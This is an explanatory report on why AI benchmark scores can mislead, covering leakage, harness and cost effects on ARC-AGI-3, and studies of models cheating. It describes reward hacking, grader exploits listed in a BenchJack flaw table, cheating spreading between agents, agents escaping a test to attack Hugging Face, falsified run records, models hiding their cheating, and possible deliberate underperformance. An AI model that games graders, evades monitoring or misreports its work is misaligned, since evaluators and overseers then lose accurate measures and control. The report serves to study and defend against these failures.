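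The clearest case of a faulty test is τ-bench Airline, in which an agent handles customers' requests. Some customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket and refuses, which leaves the booking unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so the grader passed both. A program that did nothing scored 38%, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 35% on its high setting.

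Anyone can run a do-nothing program on a new benchmark in minutes to see how much of the score can be earned without doing any of the work. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants to make such checks routine under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". A leaderboard would publish its scores together with audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks.

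### Canary strings and private items

A canary string is a unique line of text that a benchmark's makers put in its files so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. OpenAI recommends using canary strings together with password protection. Canary strings work only if developers cooperate, and they don't help once someone has copied a question without the string. Searching the training data for matching text can also miss reworded or translated questions.

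Private items are a stronger defence against leakage. The few private benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' study saturated no more slowly than public ones, but leakage and saturation can occur separately. SWE-bench Verified leaked while its best score was still around 80%, and capable models can saturate a test that never leaked. *The Benchmark Ceiling* explains that the two problems interact because leaked items stop distinguishing good models from weak ones, which leaves only the hard, unexposed items informative.

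*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of leak and argues that a private test set addresses only one. The exact number deserves little weight, because two outside raters who applied the scheme often disagreed. But at least one of the other kinds is easy to recognise. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, points out that an agent with open internet access may find the known fix during the test, even if its training data didn't contain it.

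### Renewing the items

When old items leak, benchmark makers can write new ones. The experiment with planted leaks suggests that rewording the old ones isn't enough. Opoku and Banahene also cite a 2025 study that tested twenty ways of updating a benchmark on ten models. No method that kept the questions' meaning gave reliable protection across all the benchmarks.

Entirely new test items show fewer signs of leakage at first. For *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), researchers generated new questions automatically and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess hidden parts of them. The models guessed correctly much less often than they did on existing benchmarks. The researchers suspect that some of the remaining correct guesses came from patterns in the questions.

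The benefit of a new test set can be short-lived, as DeepSWE shows. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that the leading models' scores spanned 70 points on DeepSWE, compared with 30 on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE, perhaps because the older test was contaminated, though DeepSWE's tasks are also harder. By November, two models scored far higher on DeepSWE's original tasks than on modified versions of them. Benchmarks therefore need continual renewal, and each new set of tasks may not be as hard as the last.

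### Who can see the FrontierMath questions

A private test is reliable only if the people with access to it can be trusted. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of FrontierMath's problems from the public, but OpenAI paid it to develop the benchmark. Few people knew this when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model in December 2024, and even some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch AI held back. It said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material it had access to.

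There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its verbal agreement not to train on the problems. But access can help a company even without such training, for example by showing it which kinds of mathematics to train its models on. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept the agreement, but they could compare a model's scores on problems the company has seen with its scores on problems the company hasn't seen.

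GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. The published percentages suggest that this tier has 41 problems, which would mean Astra missed only one. If so, it missed at most one of any problems in the tier that OpenAI had never seen, and leaked solutions can't explain its result on those.

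## Attempts to score without solving, by researchers and by models

A model can get a score it hasn't earned without seeing a leaked answer. In many newer benchmarks, the model works as an agent, running commands on a computer for minutes or hours, and those commands can sometimes give it access to the software that grades it. Raising a score without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking. Researchers have studied it by trying to cheat on benchmarks themselves and by observing whether models cheat without being asked.

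### An automated search for ways to cheat

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a program that directs an AI coding agent to find ways of cheating on a benchmark. The agent first identifies where the tasks and answers are, how the grader works, and where the tested model's output enters the grader. It then searches the code for eight classes of flaw and records which tasks each flaw affects. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs the benchmark to see what score the exploit gets.

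As in a normal evaluation, the exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model being tested. Otherwise it would prove nothing, since anyone who controls the whole computer can make it print 100%.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks of software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and similar work. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, the exploit scored below 90%, though it worked on all the database tasks.

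BenchJack found 219 flaws in total. The table describes the eight classes of flaw and gives one remedy for each, taken from a 30-question checklist in the same paper.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | A remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | The agent and the grader run in the same place, so the agent can change things the grader relies on. | Run the grader outside the agent's environment. |
| Reachable answers | The agent can open the reference solution, in a local folder or on a public website. | Keep reference answers off the agent's machine. |
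| Running submitted code | The grader executes text that the agent wrote. | Treat submissions as data, never as commands. |
| Open to persuasion | A language model does the grading, and the agent's answer can contain instructions to it. | Mark off the agent's text clearly and cross-check with fixed rules. |
| Weak matching | The grader looks for the right word anywhere in the answer, so a long list of guesses can pass. | Require exact matches for short answers. |
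| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some route through the grader avoids a failing mark without any check of the work, for example when the grader crashes. | Confirm that an empty submission scores zero. |
| Trusted output | The grader accepts a report, such as a list of test results, that the agent could have written. | Put tests and scoring scripts where the agent can't alter them. |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has rights that the task doesn't require, such as control of the host computer. | Grant only what the task needs. |

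Most of the flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, so the total of 219 is a poor measure of the harm they do. A shared environment or trusted output was the main flaw in six of the ten benchmarks. Both are especially damaging because they can let an agent control the reported result without understanding the task.

### Which benchmarks could be repaired

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. After one round of repairs, almost none of the original exploits worked. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new ones, and the repairs had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly hackable, but a maintainer who re-ran only the known exploit would have thought both were fixed.

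The researchers continued with AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro, the four benchmarks that had responded best. In each round, BenchJack attacked the repaired version and the other agent patched any flaws BenchJack found. After three rounds, the share of hackable tasks had fallen from near 100% to below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Wang and colleagues chose these four for their sounder designs, so the result doesn't predict how an average benchmark would do.

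Some of the others were hard to fix because the agent and the grader share an environment. Each patch blocks one way of interfering, but the agent can still reach something else that the grader depends on. Solving this requires moving the grader out of that environment, which means redesigning the benchmark.

A hack rate of zero also means only that BenchJack stopped finding exploits. Both the attacker and the defender ran on the AI tool Claude Code, so a stronger attacker might still find some. A grader that rejected every submission would be impossible to hack, so maintainers have to check that genuine solutions still pass after the repairs. Repairs against cheating on SWE-Bench Pro would not by themselves fix the roughly 30% of tasks that OpenAI found to be broken.

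### What an exploit proves about a reported score

BenchJack shows that someone can cheat on these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that any particular model did. The auditing agent had the benchmark's code, a list of flaws to look for and an instruction to cheat. A model in an ordinary evaluation usually has none of these.

The published scores on some benchmarks are evidence against wholesale cheating. If leading models had used an exploit like BenchJack's on every SWE-bench Verified task, they would have scored close to 100%, but the best score in February 2026 was 80.9%. Cheating on some of the tasks is harder to rule out, and it has happened. Wang and colleagues cite a report that IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fix from the project's version history. Without those answers its score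 would be about 61%, or somewhat more if it could have solved some of those tasks without copying.

This argument stops working near the maximum score, which is where people make AGI claims. A model that solved everything and a model that cheated on everything would have the same score. Telling them apart requires either a record of what the model did or a test that gives it little to tamper with. ARC-AGI-3 gives a model less to tamper with than most coding benchmarks do, because a model that can only look at pictures and return moves has no obvious way to reach the program that counts them. A harness that added a code interpreter would need more checking.

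### How often models cheat when nobody asks them to

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security firm Dreadnode, gave 22 leading models 23 hacking tasks and audited every run. The average model passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. All but one model cheated at least once, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the evaluation's own files.

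Cheating can therefore raise a pass rate to more than 1.5 times the honest rate. A model might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on, so its true ability could lie anywhere between the two rates. But the gap matters for claims of saturation. Kouremetis points out that Anthropic had described Cybench, a well-known set of hacking tasks, as saturated because pass rates were near 100%, without an audit for cheating. Earlier audits had suggested that cheating was rare. The US standards agency NIST, for example, had found it in 0.3% of Cybench logs.

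Kouremetis also tested whether instructions reduce cheating. One prompt told models to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search for solutions. A harsher one listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the harshest prompt. These models shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure. Four models cheated more after a warning, but the 1,518 runs amount to only one attempt per model, task and prompt, so an increase in a single model may well be due to chance.

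The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that every model it tested for cheating cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The standard error of each rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it cheats.

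These rates cover all detected attempts to cheat, including failed ones. AISI counted the attempts with an automated monitor that can miss cases, so it treats the rates as lower bounds. It also reviews run records by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

Asking the models was a poor substitute for this review. They didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

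The rate also depends heavily on the test. On AISI's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated about as often as its predecessors. According to Forkast, METR ran its own evaluation before Sol's release and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated. AISI says the cheating significantly affected METR's results.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks, not just hacking. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 private scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports figures for some of the other models in this table.

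| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences at the top of the table mean little, because a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Nearly all of the gap between Astra and the two Claude models could come from a single scenario. One scenario can't explain the rates at the bottom, where Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 to reach 62.8%.

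Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than fooling a grader. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a file that another team was still using. That is bad behaviour, but it wouldn't raise a benchmark score, so one can't subtract these percentages from a model's results elsewhere. However, some of the most capable models had the lowest rates, so cheating isn't an unavoidable by-product of capability.

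### How cheating spreads between agents

All these rates come from agents working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when agents can see one another's work, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. No honest solution could pass it, so cheating was easy to detect.

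Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of each member's submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" then cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The accepted label strongly affected how often agents copied a cheat. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take the accepted label as permission, and that the record also shows them how to cheat. The second explanation would explain why agents copied cheats they knew had failed review.

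Vaid noticed that agents in teams cheated in 33% of cases in the first round, when the shared record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. The cause was one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents that worked alone and were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that worked in teams with an empty record and weren't given it, 4 of 68 cheated. A harness could easily include such a sentence, so two laboratories running the same model on the same tasks might see very different amounts of cheating.

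Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Cheating didn't spread on a second problem, where no agent cheated in any of 3,055 submissions.

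Responses also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. That may reflect its training, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. When honest agents warned their neighbours that the test was faulty, cheating in the networks reached 12% instead of 30%. Warnings helped much less after the system had accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of warned agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

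Vaid acknowledges that the experiments were narrow. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results show how readily cheating can spread once it starts, but they don't measure how often it starts in practice.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents attack deliberately vulnerable software, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one had planted a cheating model in the test. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the technical reports that came out in August.

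METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check their method, so they looked for ways to fool that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. Checking the method as well as the answer is still a good idea, but it works only if agents can't access the checker.

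METR inferred these motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which can leave out the real causes of their behaviour. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long run records. In about 7% of the records METR evaluated, agents had successfully falsified small parts.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by accident, because the vulnerability didn't allow the attack that the task required. A configuration mistake also made a test at AISI unsolvable, and during that test a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. Vaid's tasks, by contrast, were impossible by design. Faulty tasks therefore lower the best honest score and also leave cheating as the only way to succeed, so a persistent agent may cheat.

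The benchmark score wouldn't reflect any general intelligence that the cheating itself may show. The agents in the Hugging Face incident divided up work and ran experiments for the benefit of the group, which is impressive, but a successful cheat on an impossible task would have counted only as one more software attack.

### Test awareness

Models can often recognise that they are, or may be, under evaluation. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites work by OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group Apollo Research in which leading models could reliably tell tests from real use. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which is a reason for caution about very low cheating rates, including Gray Swan's.

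Test awareness casts less doubt on high scores in capability tests, because a model can't solve a puzzle just by knowing that it's part of a benchmark. The main worry O'Brien raises about capability tests is that models might deliberately do badly to seem less dangerous. That would make scores too low, so it can't explain why a model saturates a benchmark.

Awareness of being tested could still inflate a score indirectly, if a model worked out what the grader checks for and aimed at that instead of the task. But models aren't always good at this. Forkast reports that in a test by Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples where it tried to guess the evaluation's purpose.

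### Designs that make cheating harder

The benchmarks that held up best after repairs kept the agent well separated from the grader, scored by fixed rules, and accepted answers only in a strict format. These features are easier to build in at the start than to add later. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents also have to be isolated from one another, including within any service they share.

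Isolating agents during a test makes cheating harder, but real users give their agents internet access and shared files, so the test tells us less about work that depends on them. AISI had given agents internet access in its hacking tests to match what a real attacker would have. It paused its riskiest tests after some agents used that access to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its testing: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of runs, and a review of how it designs the tests.

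Before release, the makers of a benchmark can attack it themselves. Besides the do-nothing program, they can run an agent told to cheat, which should also score zero. They have to repeat the full search after each repair, because another exploit often works once the first is blocked. They can also have people confirm that every task is solvable, and give agents a way to report a broken task without losing credit. Claude Opus 5.5 used such an option every time it saw a cheat that was accepted, though most of the agents in Vaid's experiments did not.

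Even a well-defended benchmark needs someone to read the run records, and a simple calculation shows how many. Suppose that a share $r$ of a model's successful runs involved cheating, and that a reader spots each cheat with probability $d$. The chance of finding no cheating in $m$ randomly chosen successful runs is

$$(1 - dr)^m$$

If a perfect reader finds nothing in 100 runs, $r$ is probably below 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At worst, cheating at that rate would lower a score of 99% to about 96%. If the reader misses half of all cheats, the limit on $r$ rises to 6%. Readers may miss more cheats in future, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The calculation assumes that the records are accurate, so the harness has to store them where the agent can't edit them.

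## Comparing models under the same harness, cost and time

A model's score can depend heavily on how the tester ran the model, even if it got the score without cheating, on sound tasks it had never seen. The harness controls how much the model remembers, and the budget limits how long it can think and how often it can retry. Two scores are comparable only if these conditions match, or if we know how much the differences affect the scores.

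### Two settings that tripled a score

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI found this odd because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Drawing on the records of play, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

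OpenAI replaced both features with settings from its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation for it to use at the next move. *Compaction* summarises a conversation that has grown too long, instead of deleting its beginning. Together they raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also needed only about a sixth as many output tokens, the word fragments that a model writes and companies charge for. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to start from scratch, so the higher score didn't come from extra computing.

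Each public game is worth four points, so a gain of 25 points equals about six games going from zero to full marks, which would be hard to explain by luck. Sol may have seen the public games before, but that would have helped it under both harnesses. OpenAI published only the combined effect of the settings, so we can't tell which one mattered more.

OpenAI also estimated, from ARC Prize's records of human play, that the average human tester would score 48% on these games. The average is this low because anyone slower than the median *successful* player loses points quickly. With the two settings, Sol was therefore ten points below the estimated average for human testers, though a reader who took 100% as human level would put the gap at 62 points.

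### GPT-6 Astra's scores and costs

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its 55 semi-private games under two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the model's own notes, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's context-management features, which for Astra were preserved reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, adapter |
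|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Every run with the adapter scored higher and cost less than every run without it. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved both ways, it was also about 3.66 times faster with the adapter and used 49% fewer tokens. There were 480 possible combinations (80 public and semi-private games at six effort levels), so the speed and token figures leave out most of the test, including all the games that Astra could solve only with the adapter.

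Runs with more reasoning usually cost less, and ranking these runs by effort setting would almost reverse their order by cost. A plausible explanation is that a model that thinks longer needs fewer moves, and each move requires another paid request.

Some rows are hard to explain. On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This could be chance, because ARC Prize runs each setting only once. In the bottom row, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% with effort set to "none". If that setting really switches private reasoning off, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, and the gain must have come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses.

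Small differences between the adapter scores mean little, because one game out of 55 is worth 1.8 points and the top five scores span only 1.9 points.

### Why 99.9% against 7.8% was not a like-for-like comparison

OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's score of 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's score of 7.8% on the Standard harness. The gap between them therefore included the gain from a better memory as well as the difference between the models. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web, which had repeated the comparison in its launch coverage, later pointed out the mismatch.

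The available results fill most of a two-by-two table:

| Model | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% semi-private, 13.3% public | 38.3% public |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% semi-private | 99.9% semi-private |

Sol's score on the semi-private games with the two settings is missing. Its public score of 38.3% is an imperfect substitute because the two sets of games may differ in difficulty. ARC Prize has described the private games as harder than the public ones, but states in its current testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol did better on the public games. Still, the semi-private games would have to be much easier than the public ones for Sol to come near Astra's 99.9%.

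Astra's saturating score required both a better model and a suitable harness. Sol reached only 38.3% with nearly the same harness, and Astra beat that by 24 points even without it. The table therefore doesn't support The Next Web's headline, which said that OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness and not from the model.

A similar comparison in July doesn't show which model was better, because the two tests differed in even more ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's score was from the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's was from the semi-private games with ARC Prize's harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that the foundation had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort, while OpenAI ran Sol at maximum.

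### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize's original policy was to test every model with the same prompt and no custom harness. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had built a system for the task. Claude Opus 4.6's results illustrate this concern. It scored near-perfectly on one game with a hand-built harness and zero on another. A common interface also lets readers compare companies.

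OpenAI argues that a generic harness isn't neutral. It says that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and that customers use them that way, so a test that deletes the reasoning doesn't measure the models as customers use them. The Decoder also reports a dispute about whether ARC Prize had accessed Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the supposedly equal conditions favoured Anthropic.

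François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, largely accepted OpenAI's point. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that the company didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both harnesses.

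The harness can change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives Standard scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Argon 97.5%. ARC Prize's results page had Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November, presumably with an adapter too. If so, Fable 5.2 leads clearly on the Standard harness but is slightly behind GPT-6.2 Astra with an adapter. Perhaps Fable 5.2 writes more useful notes, which matter greatly when a model can keep nothing else.

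The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. ARC Prize's policy is to give humans and AI the same testing procedure as far as possible, and its human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next. But they had to play without a code interpreter or a scratch pad. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a research harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and the guards' patrols, and a script that checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

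Testers can't always be sure which model answered. *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* reports that Anthropic screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Through the API, which most evaluators used, the same prompts got a refusal. Evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8 themselves. A score for Fable 5 could therefore include answers from Opus 4.8 or be too low because of refusals.

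### Harnesses built by other companies

Opus 5 scored 30.2% with ARC Prize's harness, and other companies soon got much higher scores from the model with other harnesses. NVIDIA connected it to AVO, an agent system it had first used to speed up the low-level programs that run on its processors. AVO stores what the agent has learned in a persistent memory, and a supervisor steps in when the agent gets stuck. On ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games, Opus 5 with AVO scored 100%, finishing all 183 levels in 6,624 moves. With VISTA, another harness, Opus 5 also finished every level but took 7,542 moves.

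NVIDIA warns against crediting AVO with the rise from 30% to 100%. Its run used a different reasoning setting and evaluation setup, and included no hidden games. The comparison with VISTA has similar problems, since the two systems differ in memory, the input the model receives and many other ways.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly the same score for Opus 5, using a simpler harness with public code. The harness writes the current board and the game's full history to text files, and gives the model ordinary tools for searching files and running programs. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

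All these harnesses keep a usable record of the game, as OpenAI's two settings do. According to Faisal, the winning entry in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition also gave the model its full history and let it search that history with code. Much of Opus 5's low score was therefore likely due to a memory problem. But NVIDIA and Strands Agents tested on public games, where developers can adjust a harness until it works. A program that replays human moves can also get 100% on those games. Astra's 99.9% is better evidence because ARC Prize ran that test on hidden games.

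### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Researchers can't tell from a single run how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the harness, but they can find out by testing several models with several harnesses on the same tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* to make such tests practical. Their software runs agents in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours, and it records cost along with accuracy. They made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for about $40,000.

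Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the 2025 study's comparisons. Astra's accuracy mostly rose with effort on the Standard harness and hardly changed with the adapter. The models in the 2025 study are now old, so its rankings are a poor guide to current ones. Its finding about effort is still a good reason to test each setting instead of assuming that the most expensive is the best.

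Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to search the run logs, and found behaviour that could not be seen from cost and accuracy alone. Some agents looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and some misused credit cards when booking flights.

### Ways to normalise cost

Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks at $1 per attempt and model B solves 80% at $3. Which is better depends on what the user needs, and there are several ways to account for cost.

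Under a **fixed budget**, every system gets the same money or hardware, and the one that solves the most tasks wins. With $300 and unlimited tasks, A attempts 300 and solves 180, while B attempts 100 and solves 80. With only 100 tasks, B solves 80, while A solves 60 and has $200 left over.

ARC Prize's Kaggle contests limit how much each entry can spend on computing. An earlier version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per task. A year later the winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal. Since entrants couldn't simply spend more during the test, most of that gain must have come from better open models and better methods.

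A fixed budget for a run doesn't limit what people spend preparing for it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public contest leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours. Even at $5 an hour, the card would cost $45, while Astra's best run on the Standard harness cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%. But Frieder's system used a harness made for these games and a large open model, compressed to fit the card and given extra training on records of the agents' play. The $45 excludes the cost of this work. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes account of preparation, so by that definition the cheaper run doesn't necessarily show more intelligence.

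The cost per solved task, which is the total cost divided by the number of successes, is $1.67 for A and $3.75 for B. A costs less than half as much by this measure, but it doesn't account for the tasks that no model solved.

**Expected cost with retries.** Suppose that the user can recognise a correct answer and keeps trying until one arrives. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average number of attempts is $1/p$ and the expected cost is

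$$\frac{c}{p}$$

This gives the same $1.67 and $3.75, but the formula has a different meaning here because the user now ends up with a solution to every task.

Often a model gets only one chance, or nobody notices its mistake until it has done harm, so the comparison should include the cost of failure. Model A costs 1 dollar per attempt and fails 40% of the time, while model B costs 3 dollars and fails 20% of the time. If a failure costs $L$ dollars, the expected total is $1 + 0.4L$ for A and $3 + 0.2L$ for B. A is the better choice when a failure costs less than 10 dollars, and B is better when it costs more. A wrong film suggestion may cost less than that, but a wrong entry in a company's accounts easily costs more.

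This result changes if the user can reliably check answers. If the user can try A up to three times and the attempts are independent, the chance of success is $1 - 0.4^3$, or 93.6%, and the average cost is $1.56. That is a higher success rate than B's at a lower cost, so it is the better choice however expensive a failure is. The user could also try A first and use B only when A fails. If B can solve everything that A can, this matches B's 80% success rate at an average cost of $2.20 instead of $3.

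A system is on the **Pareto frontier** if no other system is at least as good on both score and cost, and better on one of them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three systems from May 2026 whose makers tested them on ARC-AGI-3's public games. One scored 5.2% for $2,912, another 63.1% for $4,788, and a third, called DreamTeam, 38.1% for $18,000. DreamTeam is off the frontier because the 63.1% system scored higher for about a quarter of the money. The other two are on it, since one is cheaper and the other scores higher.

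In Astra's table, only two of the twelve runs are on the frontier, the adapter runs at max and high effort. The more expensive of the two costs $1,485 more and scores 1.3 points higher, a difference of less than one game. A frontier doesn't determine which of its members to choose, and when each system is run only once, chance can affect which systems are on it.

### When a second attempt helps

The formula $c/p$ assumes that a failed task is as likely to succeed on the next attempt as any task was on the first. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports in its launch post for Astra that Sol solved 55.9% of these tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the assumption held and every attempt had the same independent 55.9% chance, four attempts would have solved $1 - 0.441^4$, or 96%.

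Sol's results are almost exactly what we would expect if it had about an 81% chance of success per attempt on 69% of the tasks and no chance on the rest. It would then solve about 56% of all tasks in one attempt and 69% within four, and further attempts would add almost nothing. Real tasks surely vary more smoothly, but any explanation has to include many tasks on which Sol nearly always fails. The expected cost of retrying those tasks until success is enormous, regardless of the average.

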